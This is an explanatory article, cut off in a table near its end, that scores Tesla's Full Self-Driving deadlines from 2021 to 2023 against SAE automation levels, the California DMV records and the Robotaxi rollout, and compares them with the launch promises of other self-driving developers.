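# Tesla's Full Self-Driving dates from 2021 to 2023, and how to judge a self-driving deadline

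## What Tesla sold and what "self-driving" means

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance package that Tesla has offered since October 2016. With FSD switched on, the car steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on the way to a destination, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The name suggests more than driver assistance, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2021, 2022 and 2023 that the cars would drive themselves by the end of that year, but they did not. As of December 2026, Tesla runs small driverless taxi services in Texas and Florida, but customers must still supervise FSD in their own cars.

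Other developers have missed dates too, and they keep announcing new ones. Car buyers, investors and officials planning a city's transport have to decide how far to believe these dates, which is hard partly because "self-driving" has no agreed definition. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) avoids the word for advanced systems because it describes what a vehicle is doing at some moment, not what it can do, and because people apply it to cars that still need the driver's full attention. NHTSA says every car now on sale in the United States needs that attention. It is more useful to ask who does the driving, and where, than whether a car is "self-driving".

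### One trip at six levels

SAE International, a professional body of engineers, published the standard scale of driving automation in 2014. It runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and regulators and companies have used it ever since. The levels are easiest to understand by following a single journey.

A woman is driving from her home in a suburb to a theatre in the next city. Her route has two miles of residential streets, twenty miles of freeway with a traffic jam in the middle, and a downtown full of roadworks. At Level 0 she does all the driving, though the car may warn her of something in her blind spot or brake hard in an emergency. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. For example, it might keep its distance from the car in front on the freeway while she steers. At Level 2 it handles steering and speed together, whether only on the freeway or, with a more ambitious feature,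 from her driveway to the theatre door.

A person using a Level 2 system is still the driver, even if she touches neither the wheel nor the pedals for the whole trip. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout that presents SAE's chart, she must supervise constantly and steer or brake whenever safety requires it.

Level 3 is the lowest level at which the driver can look away from the road. A Level 3 feature might drive in a traffic jam while she reads her email, as long as she takes over when the car signals her to. Mercedes-Benz sold such a feature, for highway jams at up to 40 miles an hour, until January 2026.

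A Level 4 system drives within set limits and, unlike a Level 3 system, never needs a person to take over to stay safe. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE standard, describes two kinds. The first is a car with a steering wheel, which might handle the freeway alone and then need a passenger on her way to a play to drive through downtown. If she has fallen asleep, the car stops somewhere safe and she misses the play. The second is a driverless taxi, which she can't drive and which won't take her to a theatre outside its service area. Level 5 has no such limits, so she could sleep from door to door on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage. Nobody sells or operates a Level 5 system.

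NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* assigns full responsibility for driving to the driver at Level 2, to the system within its limited service area at Level 4, and to the system everywhere at Level 5. This responsibility does not determine who pays after a crash, a question of law and insurance that policymakers have not fully settled.

An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can operate at several levels in an evening. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that the level depends on the role the designers gave the human, whatever happens in practice. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is neglecting the role of driver, but she still has it. Likewise, if FSD completes the theatre trip without a mistake, it has still completed a Level 2 trip. The many videos of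 flawless drives that Tesla's admirers post are some evidence of how often the software errs on those routes, but they cannot show that it is safe to remove the human, because that depends on what happens on the rare trip that goes wrong.

The developer's intention also matters in US regulation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes, classifies a prototype as an automated driving system (Level 3 or above) if its developer intends it to become one, including when a safety operator is on board. Companies must then report even crashes that cause only a tow-away or property damage. For Level 2 systems, they must report a crash only if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user is hit.

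### Where the system works

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses SAE's definition, which covers geography, weather, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. One feature's domain might be freeway traffic jams, and another's a single neighbourhood on dry days. A Level 4 car whose domain excludes rain has to notice if rain starts during a trip and pull over safely, or else not set out.

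*Driving Automation Definitions* describes a developer's stated level and domain as "a promise to the public" about what the feature can do. Progress on one implies little about progress on the other. FSD operates at Level 2 on nearly every road in North America, while Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs driverless taxis at Level 4 in parts of certain cities. Their overall progress therefore can't be ranked on a single scale. A company can also claim to have kept its whole promise when it has kept only half, either by removing the human driver but shrinking the domain, or by widening the domain but keeping the human driver.

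Tesla calls driving "supervised" when a human must be ready to take over at any moment, which makes it Level 2. It calls driving "unsupervised" when no human has to be ready, which makes it Level 4 or 5, depending on where the system works. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, though Tesla uses the word more loosely, as a brand. When its Robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor and could stop the car. Tesla didn't begin adding unsupervised cars to the fleet until January 2026.

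### The product, from 2016 to 2026

Tesla announced on 19 October 2016 that every car then leaving its factory had the hardware for full self-driving, at a level of safety well above a human's. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprints the announcement, which lists eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward-facing radar and a new on-board computer with more than 40 times the power of the old one. Musk told reporters the same day that this was hardware for Level 5. Tesla planned to deliver the software later through wireless updates. At first, the new cars lacked automatic emergency braking and lane holding, which the older cars had, until Tesla had calibrated the new system over millions of miles.

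Customers could pay for FSD immediately, though most of what they were buying would come later as a software download. The option cost $3,000, on top of $5,000 for a lesser package called Enhanced Autopilot. The California Department of Motor Vehicles notice *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* quotes Tesla's advertising, which described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That describes at least Level 4, and because no limits are mentioned, a buyer could reasonably read it as Level 5. The department says the cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla advertised them this way and still cannot.

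Four years passed before FSD could steer a car through a city. In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of drivers FSD Beta, an unfinished version for them to test on city streets. By September 2022 Tesla had 160,000 testers in the United States and Canada, and that November it opened the beta to every North American customer who had bought the package. The price rose from $5,000 in April 2019 to $15,000 in September 2022, then later fell to $8,000. Since February 2026 Tesla has offered FSD only by subscription.

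The software improved a great deal over those years, but the driver was still responsible for driving the car. Tesla states on its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that none of the features make the car autonomous or replace the driver. In the owner's manual chapter of the same title, it tells drivers, "You are driving Model Y at all times." A cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention. If she ignores repeated warnings, FSD shuts off for the rest of the trip, and after five such shut-offs she loses access to it for a week.

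Tesla adopted the word "Supervised" late, in place of "Full Self-Driving Capability", a term the California DMV condemned as misleading in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). In Europe, Tesla has dropped the old name entirely and now sells the system as Tesla Assisted Driving, after German objections, according to the journalist Fred Lambert of the electric-car news site Electrek (*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

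In October 2026, investors asked when unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, answered that it would be the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he described owners adding their cars to the taxi fleet that Tesla manages, so a car would drive itself only where the Robotaxi service already runs. That service covered small parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on low-speed routes away from highways, and every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver. This would be a real advance if it happened on time, but much less than what people paid for in 2016. Some of them will not get even that without new equipment, since Musk has conceded that the HW3 computer, which Tesla fitted from 2019 to about 2023, cannot drive unsupervised.

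### From cameras to steering wheel, and how Waymo differs

FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using images from cameras on all sides of the car. Neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on many examples instead of writing rules by hand, identify things such as lane edges, cyclists and red lights in the images. The on-board computer uses the results to build a model of the scene. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and the car's controls carry out the choice, repeating the process many times a second.

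Tesla's manual gives the example of a car backing out of a driveway ahead. The system slows or stops. If the other car stops halfway across the lane, the system drives around it when there is room. The networks may miss the car or misjudge its speed, and the planner may overestimate the gap. Tesla warns drivers never to assume that the system will stop at or continue through a given junction. Such errors are tolerable at Level 2 because the driver catches them. Without a driver, the system must catch its own errors or make them so rarely that they do not matter.

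Waymo's cars go through the same broad steps with more information. Besides cameras, they use lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and three-dimensional street maps that Waymo prepares in advance, accurate to centimetres. Tesla decided against lidar from the start. Fortune (2016) noted that Google, Ford and others were using it, and that doing without it might save Tesla money in the short term. Tesla later dropped radar and ultrasonic sensors from new cars.

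Waymo and Tesla differ as much in their business as in their sensors. Waymo owns its fleet, chooses its cities, and opens a service when it judges that the cars can manage there without a driver. Tesla sells cars to the public, who take them anywhere, and trains its networks on the driving of millions of owners. The attraction of Tesla's plan is that, if the software ever became good enough, an update could make a very large number of cars driverless almost at once, with no need to prepare each city first. The drawback is that the software has to work everywhere an owner might go, using sensors cheap enough for a family car. The two companies' announcements therefore need different handling, because Waymo can name the city where it will open a service, while Musk has usually named a year and left the reader to suppose that he meant everywhere.

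The contrast has narrowed lately. On the same call in October 2026, Elluswamy said that Tesla was building its own maps from what its fleet learns, to help with speed limits, parking and routing. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*, recalls that Musk had long called map-dependent systems brittle, and argues that Tesla's cars now do the same job as Waymo's. That goes a little too far, because a map that records speed limits and car park entrances is less demanding to make than one that fixes every kerb to the centimetre, and this affects how fast a service can spread. But with mapped streets and small taxi zones, Tesla's driverless plans look more like Waymo's than they did in 2016.

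### The order of the checks

To judge an announced self-driving date, one should first settle what was promised, including the level of automation, the domain, whose cars are covered, and what would count as delivery. The next step is to check how the speaker's earlier dates and other developers' dates turned out. After that come the practical conditions, which are whether the cars have the hardware, whether the developer can get enough chips for the cars and for the computers that train the software, how far the software is from driving without a human, and how long it will take to prove it safe and obtain permission. One should then ask what the speaker stands to gain or lose by naming a date, and only then set a date of one's own.

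## Scoring Tesla's dates from 2021 to 2023

Nobody can score "self-driving by the end of the year" as right or wrong without first writing down the event, the place, the number of cars, whether a human supervises, the date, and any condition the speaker attached. The best day to do this is the day of the announcement, because once the deadline has passed, the developer and its critics both tend to remember whichever version suits them.

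On Tesla's earnings call of 27 January 2021, Musk said he was "highly confident the car will drive itself" that year, and more reliably than a human. He named no place and no number of cars, but he went on to talk about the cars Tesla ships becoming robotaxis, so a listener could reasonably take him to mean customers' cars, wherever customers drive. Rev's *Tesla, Inc. TSLA Q4 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2021) shows that he meant a car that needs no supervision. When an investor asked why he was confident of Level 5 in 2021, he pointed to the technical roadmap and the progress between versions of the beta, and did not object to the level. The month before, a moderator at an award ceremony had asked whether by "full autonomy" he meant Level 5. NBC Bay Area (2021) reported that he nodded and said, "Yes, yes," attaching no condition.

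Stated in full, the promise was that by 31 December 2021 customers' Teslas would drive themselves anywhere, without supervision and more reliably than a human driver. They did not meet that standard by the deadline and still do not.

Each missed promise then gets a slip, the time between the announced date and the day the event happened. If the event has not happened, the slip is counted to 5 December 2026. If only part of it has happened, the slip for the rest continues to grow. Where the wording allows two readings, it is fairest to score both. The score should also record how confident the speaker was, because missing a date given as an aim is a smaller error than missing one given as certain, though the buyer waits just as long.

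### Four phrases to pin down

Software developers call a product "feature complete" when every planned function exists in some form, however badly it works. In Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, Lambert explains that Tesla already had Autopilot for highways and Smart Summon for car parks, so adding steering on city streets would complete the set. Musk meant more by the phrase. In February 2019 he promised "feature complete" self-driving that year and explained that the car would find its owner in a car park and drive her to her destination without an intervention. A few drivers got city-street steering in October 2020, about ten months late, and the rest of the North American buyers got it in November 2022, about 35 months late. Tesla has not delivered the unaided trips Musk described, because no customer can count on driving without having to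 intervene.

Tesla's lawyers distinguished between being feature complete and driving without supervision. In December 2020 Eric Williams, the company's associate general counsel, wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that Tesla expected the final release of the city-streets feature to remain at Level 2. A car can therefore be feature complete and still need a supervising driver for its whole life.

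"Safer than a human" lacks a unit and a benchmark. On the January 2021 call, Musk said the software had to become 99.9999% reliable "with respect to an accident" and better than a human by at least 100% or 200%. He did not say what the 99.9999% measured. If he meant miles, it allows one accident in a million miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so the car would go twice as far between crashes, which roughly matches his "100%". If he meant trips, and the average trip is ten miles, the same figure allows one accident in ten million miles, which is twenty times better than the human rate. The comparison also depends on which human crashes are counted. Including unreported crashes brings the human rate nearer to one per 200,000 miles, which makes a car that crashes once in a million miles look five times as good as a human.

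Crash figures for FSD with an attentive owner at the wheel measure the software and the owner together, so they cannot establish how the software would perform alone. Musk himself has not treated being safer than a human as the final goal. MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2021 Earnings Call Transcript* records him calling it "a low standard, not a high standard" in January 2022, minutes before he used it to define what Tesla would achieve that year.

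"Wide release" describes how many people have a product, so a deadline for it needs to specify which product. Tesla can release a supervised beta widely, as it did, without any car driving alone. The deadline also needs to specify who must receive the product. Until November 2022, customers who had paid for FSD still needed a high score for careful driving from Tesla's software to get the beta.

The condition "subject to regulatory approval" excuses a missed date only if a regulator caused the delay. For that to be the case, the developer must have had a finished product and a pending application. In its December 2020 letter, Tesla committed to seeking permits if it developed features at Level 3 or above, which implies that it had none to submit. Two years later, Reuters (2022) described Tesla as awaiting approval for cars to drive without human oversight, but also reported that Musk hoped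 for an update in 2023 that would show regulators the system was much safer than the average driver. Tesla was at that point waiting for its own software, however regulators might later have responded to it.

### The dates before 2021

Musk had been giving dates for years before 2021. In October 2015 he put full autonomy about three years away, and in December about two. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch by the end of 2017, and in February 2018 that it could probably do so in three to six months. In 2017 he said that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel by about 2019, and in March 2018 he expected self-driving to cover all modes of driving by the end of 2019. He made his largest promise in April 2019: "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road", though he said regulators would not approve them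 everywhere. In April 2020 he still expected the robotaxi function that year, but called regulatory approval "the big unknown". In July 2020 he expected the basic functionality for Level 5 by December. All of these dates had passed when Tesla first carried passengers with no employee in the car, in January 2026, about 61 months after the end of 2020. On 4 December 2026 it had 1,958 robotaxis on the Texas register, about 0.2% of a million.

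### Nine forecasts in thirty months

Musk made at least nine dated forecasts between January 2021 and July 2023. Transcripts are the best check on them. Besides the two calls already mentioned, Rev's *Tesla Q1 Earnings Call 2022 Transcript* (2022) covers the April 2022 call, and Electrek published the relevant passage from October 2022. Adomaitis and Buli's *Elon Musk* (2022), a Reuters report from Stavanger, Norway, covers the August 2022 speech.

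| Date and venue | Musk's words | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021, earnings call | "highly confident the car will drive itself" | End of 2021 | Missed; customers still supervise | 59 months so far |
| January 2022, earnings call | "I would be shocked if we do not" | End of 2022 | Missed; customers still supervise | 47 months so far |
| April 2022, earnings call, on matching human ability | "I think we will achieve that this year" | End of 2022 | No agreed test; customers still supervise | 47 months so far |
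| April 2022, earnings call, on a purpose-built robotaxi | "aspire to reach volume production of that in 2024" | End of 2024 | Production began slowly in April 2026 | 16 months to first production; 23 so far to volume |
| August 2022, energy conference in Norway | "self-driving in wide release at least in the U.S." | End of 2022 | Kept for the supervised beta; missed for driving alone | None for the beta; 47 months so far for driving alone |
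| October 2022, earnings call, on having no one in the car | "without a question" | End of 2023 | Missed; a few taxis from January 2026 | 25 months for taxis; 35 so far for customers |
| May 2023, CNBC interview, on full autonomy | "gonna happen this year" | End of 2023 | Missed | 25 months for taxis; 35 so far for customers |
| July 2023, AI conference in Shanghai, on SAE levels | "what you would call four or five" | End of 2023 | Missed; Level 4 taxis from January 2026 | 25 months for taxis; 35 so far for customers |
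| July 2023, earnings call | "better than human by the end of this year" | End of 2023 | Missed; customers still supervise | 35 months so far |

Except for the 2024 robotaxi and the "without a question" deadline of October 2022, every deadline was the end of the year in which Musk was speaking. That left eleven months in January 2021 and about five in July 2023, so he was making quite different claims about how near the software was, although they sounded the same.

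The January 2022 call shows how a forecast can become more definite. In his opening remarks, Musk said he was completely confident that Tesla would achieve full self-driving, without giving a date, and offered 2022 as "my personal guess". He said a software update would make cars that customers already owned self-driving. By the end of the investors' questions, he said he would be "shocked" if it did not happen that year. MarketBeat's machine-written summary of the call states that Tesla was confident of Level 4 in 2022, but the words "level 4" came from an investor's question. Musk answered in terms of full self-driving that was safer than a human and did not name a level, so a reader who scored the summary would be judging his forecast against the wrong event.

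Three months later an investor noted that Musk's timelines had come with "not optimal accuracy" and asked for data such as the number of miles between interventions. According to Rev, Musk replied that he had never worked on a technology with more "false dawns", moments when a breakthrough seemed close and did not come. He still forecast success that year. He gave no figures, and instead suggested that investors join the beta, which had more than 100,000 people by then, and judge the improvement for themselves. An investor who did so would have learned how the car performed on her own routes, but she could not have worked out a date from that.

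By July 2023, Musk was adding a warning to his forecast that the software would be better than a human by the end of the year: "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

### What Tesla told California in March 2021

Of the nine forecasts, only the one from January 2021 has a public record of Tesla's engineers discussing it with a regulator before the deadline passed. The California DMV, which licenses autonomous vehicles in the state, had been pressing Tesla for details of its software since late 2019. Williams's December letter was one reply, and another, from November 2020, listed what the beta could not recognise or respond to. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes the list, which includes road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. Two months after Tesla sent the November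 reply, Musk told investors that he was highly confident about 2021.

On 9 March 2021, four DMV officials held a half-hour video call with four people from Tesla, including Williams and CJ Moore, the director of Autopilot software. Miguel Acosta, who headed the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote a memo about the call the same day. The DMV released the memo that May in response to a public-records request from Aaron Greenspan of PlainSite, a legal transparency website (California DMV, 2021).

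The officials began with the size of the city-streets pilot, which Musk called the public beta. Tesla counted 824 cars in 37 states. Employees drove 753, and the other 71 belonged to people outside the company. Musk had told investors in January that almost 1,000 people were in the beta, which was roughly right, but he had not mentioned that nine in ten worked for Tesla. Participants had driven a little over 153,000 miles with the feature, and Tesla was about to expand the group to around 1,600.

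Acosta's team asked how new participants would learn the feature's limits. Tesla had been phoning each participant and was now making a video. The team also asked about a tweet Musk had posted that day, telling owners roughly when a download button for the next version would appear. Tesla said it could not comment on the specifics of the button. New participants would come partly from referrals, and Tesla would vet them using their driving data. When the feature failed or a driver switched it off, Tesla collected the video and labelled it so that engineers could improve the software.

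The officials then asked Moore to address, as an engineer, Musk's statements about reaching Level 5 by the end of the calendar year. Acosta recorded the answer as "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." Tesla was at Level 2, and to move to higher levels its cars would have to drive roughly one or two million miles per driver interaction. Tesla's representatives said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, but they could not say whether it would bring the cars to Level 5 by then.

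Moore's threshold was one driver interaction per million miles, and the pilot's 153,000 miles were less than a sixth of that distance. Even if no driver had touched the controls, the pilot could not have shown in March 2021 that the cars were ready, and it would have had to grow enormously to show it by December. Nobody outside Tesla could have made this comparison in January, when Musk spoke, because neither number was public.

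The officials also asked how Tesla would recognise an advance from one level to the next. Tesla answered that it was "firmly in L2" and that its team drove the cars every day before each release, so it would see anything like Level 3 performance coming well in advance.

In a follow-up letter on 21 April, Acosta recorded Tesla's assurance that the feature was Level 2, "notwithstanding other public messaging" from the company, and reminded Williams of the promise to seek permits for anything higher. He asked Tesla to be clear with customers and the public, and warned that misunderstanding the technology's limits "can have tragic consequences". Williams replied the next evening, thanking Acosta and saying he would call with an update on general progress. He added, "it's minor, nothing big".

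Some newspapers slightly overstated the memo. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* describes Moore as correcting a claim about what the cars could do, but the officials had asked about a forecast. Tesla, Moore and the DMV were not immediately available for comment when Jin (2021) reported the story for Reuters. The memo is one official's notes, not a transcript, and the DMV redacted part of it as internal deliberation. Williams's friendly reply does not confirm the remark about engineering reality, because Acosta had left that remark out of his letter and Williams had nothing to dispute.

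Lambert defended Musk at the time in Electrek's *Tesla is more cautious about Full Self-Driving timeline with regulators*. He called the issue overblown, since engineers will always be more careful with a regulator than their chief executive is on Twitter, and he thought Musk sincerely believed the dates. That may well be true, but sincerity doesn't make the January promise a sound forecast. That depends on whether anyone had a schedule with steps in it, and by Tesla's own account, Musk had predicted Level 5 in 2021 by extending a trend line.

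Tesla and the DMV kept talking, but less warmly. In August 2022 the department accused Tesla of misleading consumers about Autopilot and FSD, and it won the case in December 2025. On 26 October 2022 Tesla demonstrated the beta at the DMV's headquarters in Sacramento. Tesla had tried to keep out the department's outside consultants, and Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims* quotes an email in which Tesla's California policy lead complained of their "bias". Acosta replied that the consultants were helping with the review, and they attended.

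### The promise that Tesla half kept

In Stavanger on 29 August 2022, Musk named two goals he was "trying to ideally get done" before the end of the year. One was to get SpaceX's Starship rocket into orbit. The other was to have self-driving Tesla cars in wide release at least in the United States and potentially in Europe, "depending on regulatory approval".

Reporters interpreted this differently. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, reported that Musk hoped Teslas would be fully self-driving by the end of the year, and noted the years of delays. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Elon Musk Focusing On Wide Release Of FSD Before Year's End* (2022) took him to mean only a wide release of the beta. Musk's pledge to shareholders earlier that month of "widespread deployment of FSD beta" in North America during 2022 supports InsideEVs' reading. Fortune (2022) noted that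 the release might allow Tesla to count up to $1 billion in software revenue that it had so far deferred, which gave the company a solid reason to care about the beta's release in particular.

Tesla opened the beta to all North American buyers on 24 November, five weeks before the deadline, and dropped the driving score requirement. Motor Authority pointed out that the software was still a driver-assistance system. Tesla kept its promise, at least in the United States, if that meant a wide release of the beta. A European release had only ever been a possibility. But if Tesla promised cars that drive themselves, it missed the deadline and is 47 months late so far.

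The condition about approval doesn't help us choose between the two. Adomaitis and Buli set off "potentially in Europe" with punctuation, which suggests that approval was a worry only for Europe. The IET's version has no such punctuation, so the condition could cover both the US and Europe. The difference didn't matter, because American owners could have the supervised beta without prior regulatory approval, and nothing else was ready.

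The beta reading is the fairer one for the Stavanger speech, given what Musk had told shareholders. What he said on the October 2022 earnings call is harder to excuse. Electrek quotes him describing a drive from a friend's house to the Texas factory on which he never touched the controls. He correctly distinguished that kind of trip from one with nobody in the car, which would need what he called the "march of 9s", the slow climb from 99% reliability to 99.9% and onward. He then said Tesla would be "pretty close" to having no one in the car by the end of 2022 and would certainly get there in 2023, so he can't have meant a supervised beta. He had also said that month that the software would not win approval in 2022, so "pretty close" could only have referred to what the cars were capable of.

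### From Austin to eight cities

On Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, Musk promised a paid service, which he described as "unsupervised, no one in the car, Full Self Driving in Austin in June" (AllMind, *TSLA Q4 2024 Earnings Call*). This promise is much better than those of 2021 to 2023 and easier to score, because it specifies nearly every detail. Tesla opened the service on 22 June 2025, with the city, month and fares as he had said. But every car had a safety monitor aboard, only invited passengers could ride, and the hours and area were limited. Tesla began taking the monitors out of some cars in January 2026, about seven months late.

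Tesla fully met one of its dates in the summer of 2025. It had set 28 June for the first car to drive itself from the factory to a buyer's home, and a Model Y made the trip of about 15 miles with nobody aboard. After the car arrived, Tesla put the ordinary supervised version of FSD back on it.

Tesla also missed the broader deadlines Musk set in 2025. In April he was confident that people would be able to fall asleep in their cars and wake at their destination in many American cities by December. In July he thought Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by then, and that some customers would have unsupervised driving in their own cars. In September he said there should be no safety driver by the end of the year. At the end of the year, Tesla still had monitors in its cars in Austin and safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its service had opened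 in July. The September promise came closest, since about three weeks after the deadline some of the Austin cars began running without a monitor on board. Deutsche Bank's analysts described the rollout as "clearly tracking behind schedule".

Tesla planned to add seven cities in the first half of 2026 but added two, Dallas and Houston. It added three in Florida in July and two more in Texas in November.

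| Metropolitan area | First rides without a monitor | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | January 2026 | 690 |
| Dallas | 18 April 2026 | 150 |
| Houston | 18 April 2026 | 254 |
| Miami | 3 July 2026 | 59 |
| Orlando | 21 July 2026 | 26 |
| Tampa | 21 July 2026 | 24 |
| Fort Worth | 2 November 2026 | 144 |
| San Antonio | 9 November 2026 | 274 |

The eight areas total about 1,620 square miles, and the cars in them have run around the clock since 12 November. The Bay Area service covers almost 1,100 square miles, more than any of the eight, but still has a safety driver in every car. Tesla has found it easier to expand where its cars can drive than to remove the human supervising them, as it did with FSD in customers' cars.

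Reported totals for the taxis' unsupervised miles range from nearly 2 million to more than 3.3 million, the latter for October 2026, probably because they count different miles or stop at different dates. Tesla's July total of 2.4 million was for paid miles, which only partly overlap with unsupervised miles. Paid miles include supervised trips in the Bay Area, for example, and leave out the unsupervised miles an empty car drives to pick someone up in Dallas. The end date matters because the fleet is growing quickly. Texas had 319 registered Cybercabs, the two-seat car Tesla built for this service, on 10 October and 449 on 21 October. A mileage figure without a definition and a date is best left out of any comparison.

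The Texas register listed 1,958 Tesla robotaxis in early December, and Tesla is allowed to run them without a driver. That count doesn't show how many carry passengers on a given day, and riders in Austin were complaining of long waits that autumn.

Musk's latest forecast to come due is from January 2026. He expected fully autonomous cars to be running by December in "dozens of major cities" and, if regulators approved, across at least a quarter of the country and perhaps half. A quarter of the United States might mean its area, people or states, so the number of cities is easier to check. With less than four weeks to go, Tesla has reached eight cities, all in two states. Customers' own cars were to follow later, and Tesla now gives a date in 2027 for those.

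### The robotaxi without a steering wheel

In April 2022, Musk told investors that Tesla was working on a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals and aspired to volume production in 2024. He deserves some credit for wording this as an aim. The plan was not yet firm inside Tesla, because Musk wanted the robotaxi to be the next vehicle, while his executives wanted a platform that could also be used for a cheap car with ordinary controls. He gave way that September. Tesla unveiled the robotaxi as the Cybercab in October 2024, less than three months before the original deadline, and by then the date for volume production was 2026. Fortune (2025) was still reporting that date in April 2025, along with plans to build the car in the millions.

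Tesla finished its first production Cybercab in February 2026 and began formal production in April, the month Musk had named in January. Production began about 16 months late, counting from the end of 2024. Paid rides started in Austin in early September and in Dallas on 19 November.

That figure makes Tesla look better than it should, because the promise was volume production, and Musk had warned that output would be "very slow" at first. He did not say in 2022 how many cars would count as volume production. But when asked on the same call about Tesla's new factories in Berlin and Texas, he said, according to Rev's transcript, that a factory typically needs nine to twelve months from the start of production to make good cars in volume, and about twelve to reach 5,000 a week. By that measure, the Cybercab would reach volume production between January and April 2027, at least two years late.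 By 4 December 2026, Tesla had registered 1,224 Cybercabs in Texas. It has presumably built more than it has registered, but 1,224 is only about a quarter of one week's output at 5,000 a week.

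## Comparing other developers' dates

Musk's record alone can't show whether he forecast unusually badly or every developer was late. That requires the base rate, which is how often developers have kept similar promises on time. The base rate also gives a starting estimate for any new date from any company. If developers had kept half of their self-driving dates, a new one would deserve some trust before anyone looked at the technology, but if they had kept almost none, whoever announced a new date would need strong evidence that it was different.

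### Choosing the group

How Tesla compares with other developers depends heavily on which promises are counted. Promises like Tesla's come from a developer with its own programme or a named partner, and they set a deadline for an event at Level 4 or above. This excludes forecasts by analysts and academics, who have no product to deliver, and announcements with no date. In May 2018, for instance, Waymo agreed to take up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans but did not say by when, so that promise cannot be called late.

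Comparing Tesla only with well-known companies can mislead, because those companies may be remembered for how they turned out, and the outcome is what the comparison is meant to predict. Waymo, Baidu, Zoox and Aurora have all put driverless vehicles on the road and stayed in business. A sample of only these four would suggest that developers always deliver, typically about 20 months late, so that any date can be trusted once two years are added. Looking only at Uber's fatal crash, the closure of Argo AI and the end of Cruise would instead suggest that driverless cars never arrive.

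The remedy is to list companies by what they promised at the time and only then look up what happened. The result also depends on when one looks. In *Automated and Connected Driving*, Jungblut, Grube and colleagues (2024) compared predicted dates for passenger cars with the dates on which companies reached each level, and described Waymo and Cruise as the leaders in Level 4 driving. General Motors (GM), which owned Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

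The list below probably makes the industry's record look better than it is, because small start-ups that folded quietly are the hardest to find. It could also miss promises that a company kept without publicity, but a driverless launch that met its deadline in 2019 or 2020 would have been front-page news.

### Thirteen promises

The table lists one launch promise for each developer or partnership, all made between 2013 and 2021. The slip is the time from the promised deadline to the first driverless trips that members of the public or freight customers could use. A deadline that names only a year counts as 31 December of that year. Where a company made several promises, the table lists a prominent one with a checkable event, and a different choice would change some slips by about a year.

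| Developer | Announced | Promise | Deadline | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | August 2013 | Self-driving in several models on sale | End of 2020 | Sells supervised systems only | 71 months so far |
| Volvo | December 2013 | 100 self-driving cars with customers in Gothenburg | End of 2017 | Lent supervised cars to a few families, then dropped the plan | Abandoned |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye | July 2016 | Fully automated driving in series production | End of 2021 | BMW launched the car with driver assistance and changed partners | Abandoned |
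| Ford (with Argo AI from 2017) | August 2016 | Level 4 ride-hailing car without steering wheel or pedals, in high volume | End of 2021 | Closed Argo in October 2022 | Abandoned |
| Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | September 2021 | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 | Abandoned |
| Audi and Nvidia | January 2017 | Level 4 Audi on the road | End of 2020 | Never sold one | Abandoned |
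| Baidu | April 2017 | Full autonomy on highways and city streets | End of 2020 | Driverless paid rides in parts of two cities, August 2022 | 19 months |
| GM's Cruise | November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in dense cities | End of 2019 | Opened to the public February 2022; GM ended it in December 2024 | 25 months |
| Uber | January 2018 | Self-driving cars in real service | July 2019 | Sold the unit to Aurora in January 2021 | Abandoned |
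| Waymo | March 2018 | Driverless taxi service for the public in Phoenix | End of 2018 | Opened October 2020 | 21 months |
| Zoox | July 2018 | Commercial robotaxi service | End of 2020 | Free public rides in Las Vegas, September 2025 | 56 months |
| Aurora | 2021 | Commercial driverless trucks in selected states | End of 2023 | Dallas to Houston, May 2025 | 16 months |
| TuSimple | 2021 | Commercial Level 4 trucks | End of 2024 | Left the US market from December 2023 | Abandoned |

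Nissan never announced that it had given up on its 2013 promise. It released a hands-off highway system in 2019, but the driver has to keep watching the road, so the promise is still overdue. Volvo's Drive Me programme was meant to give ordinary families cars that drove themselves on selected roads. By the deadline, a few families had cars but had to supervise the driving. Volvo postponed the self-driving version to 2021 and never delivered it.

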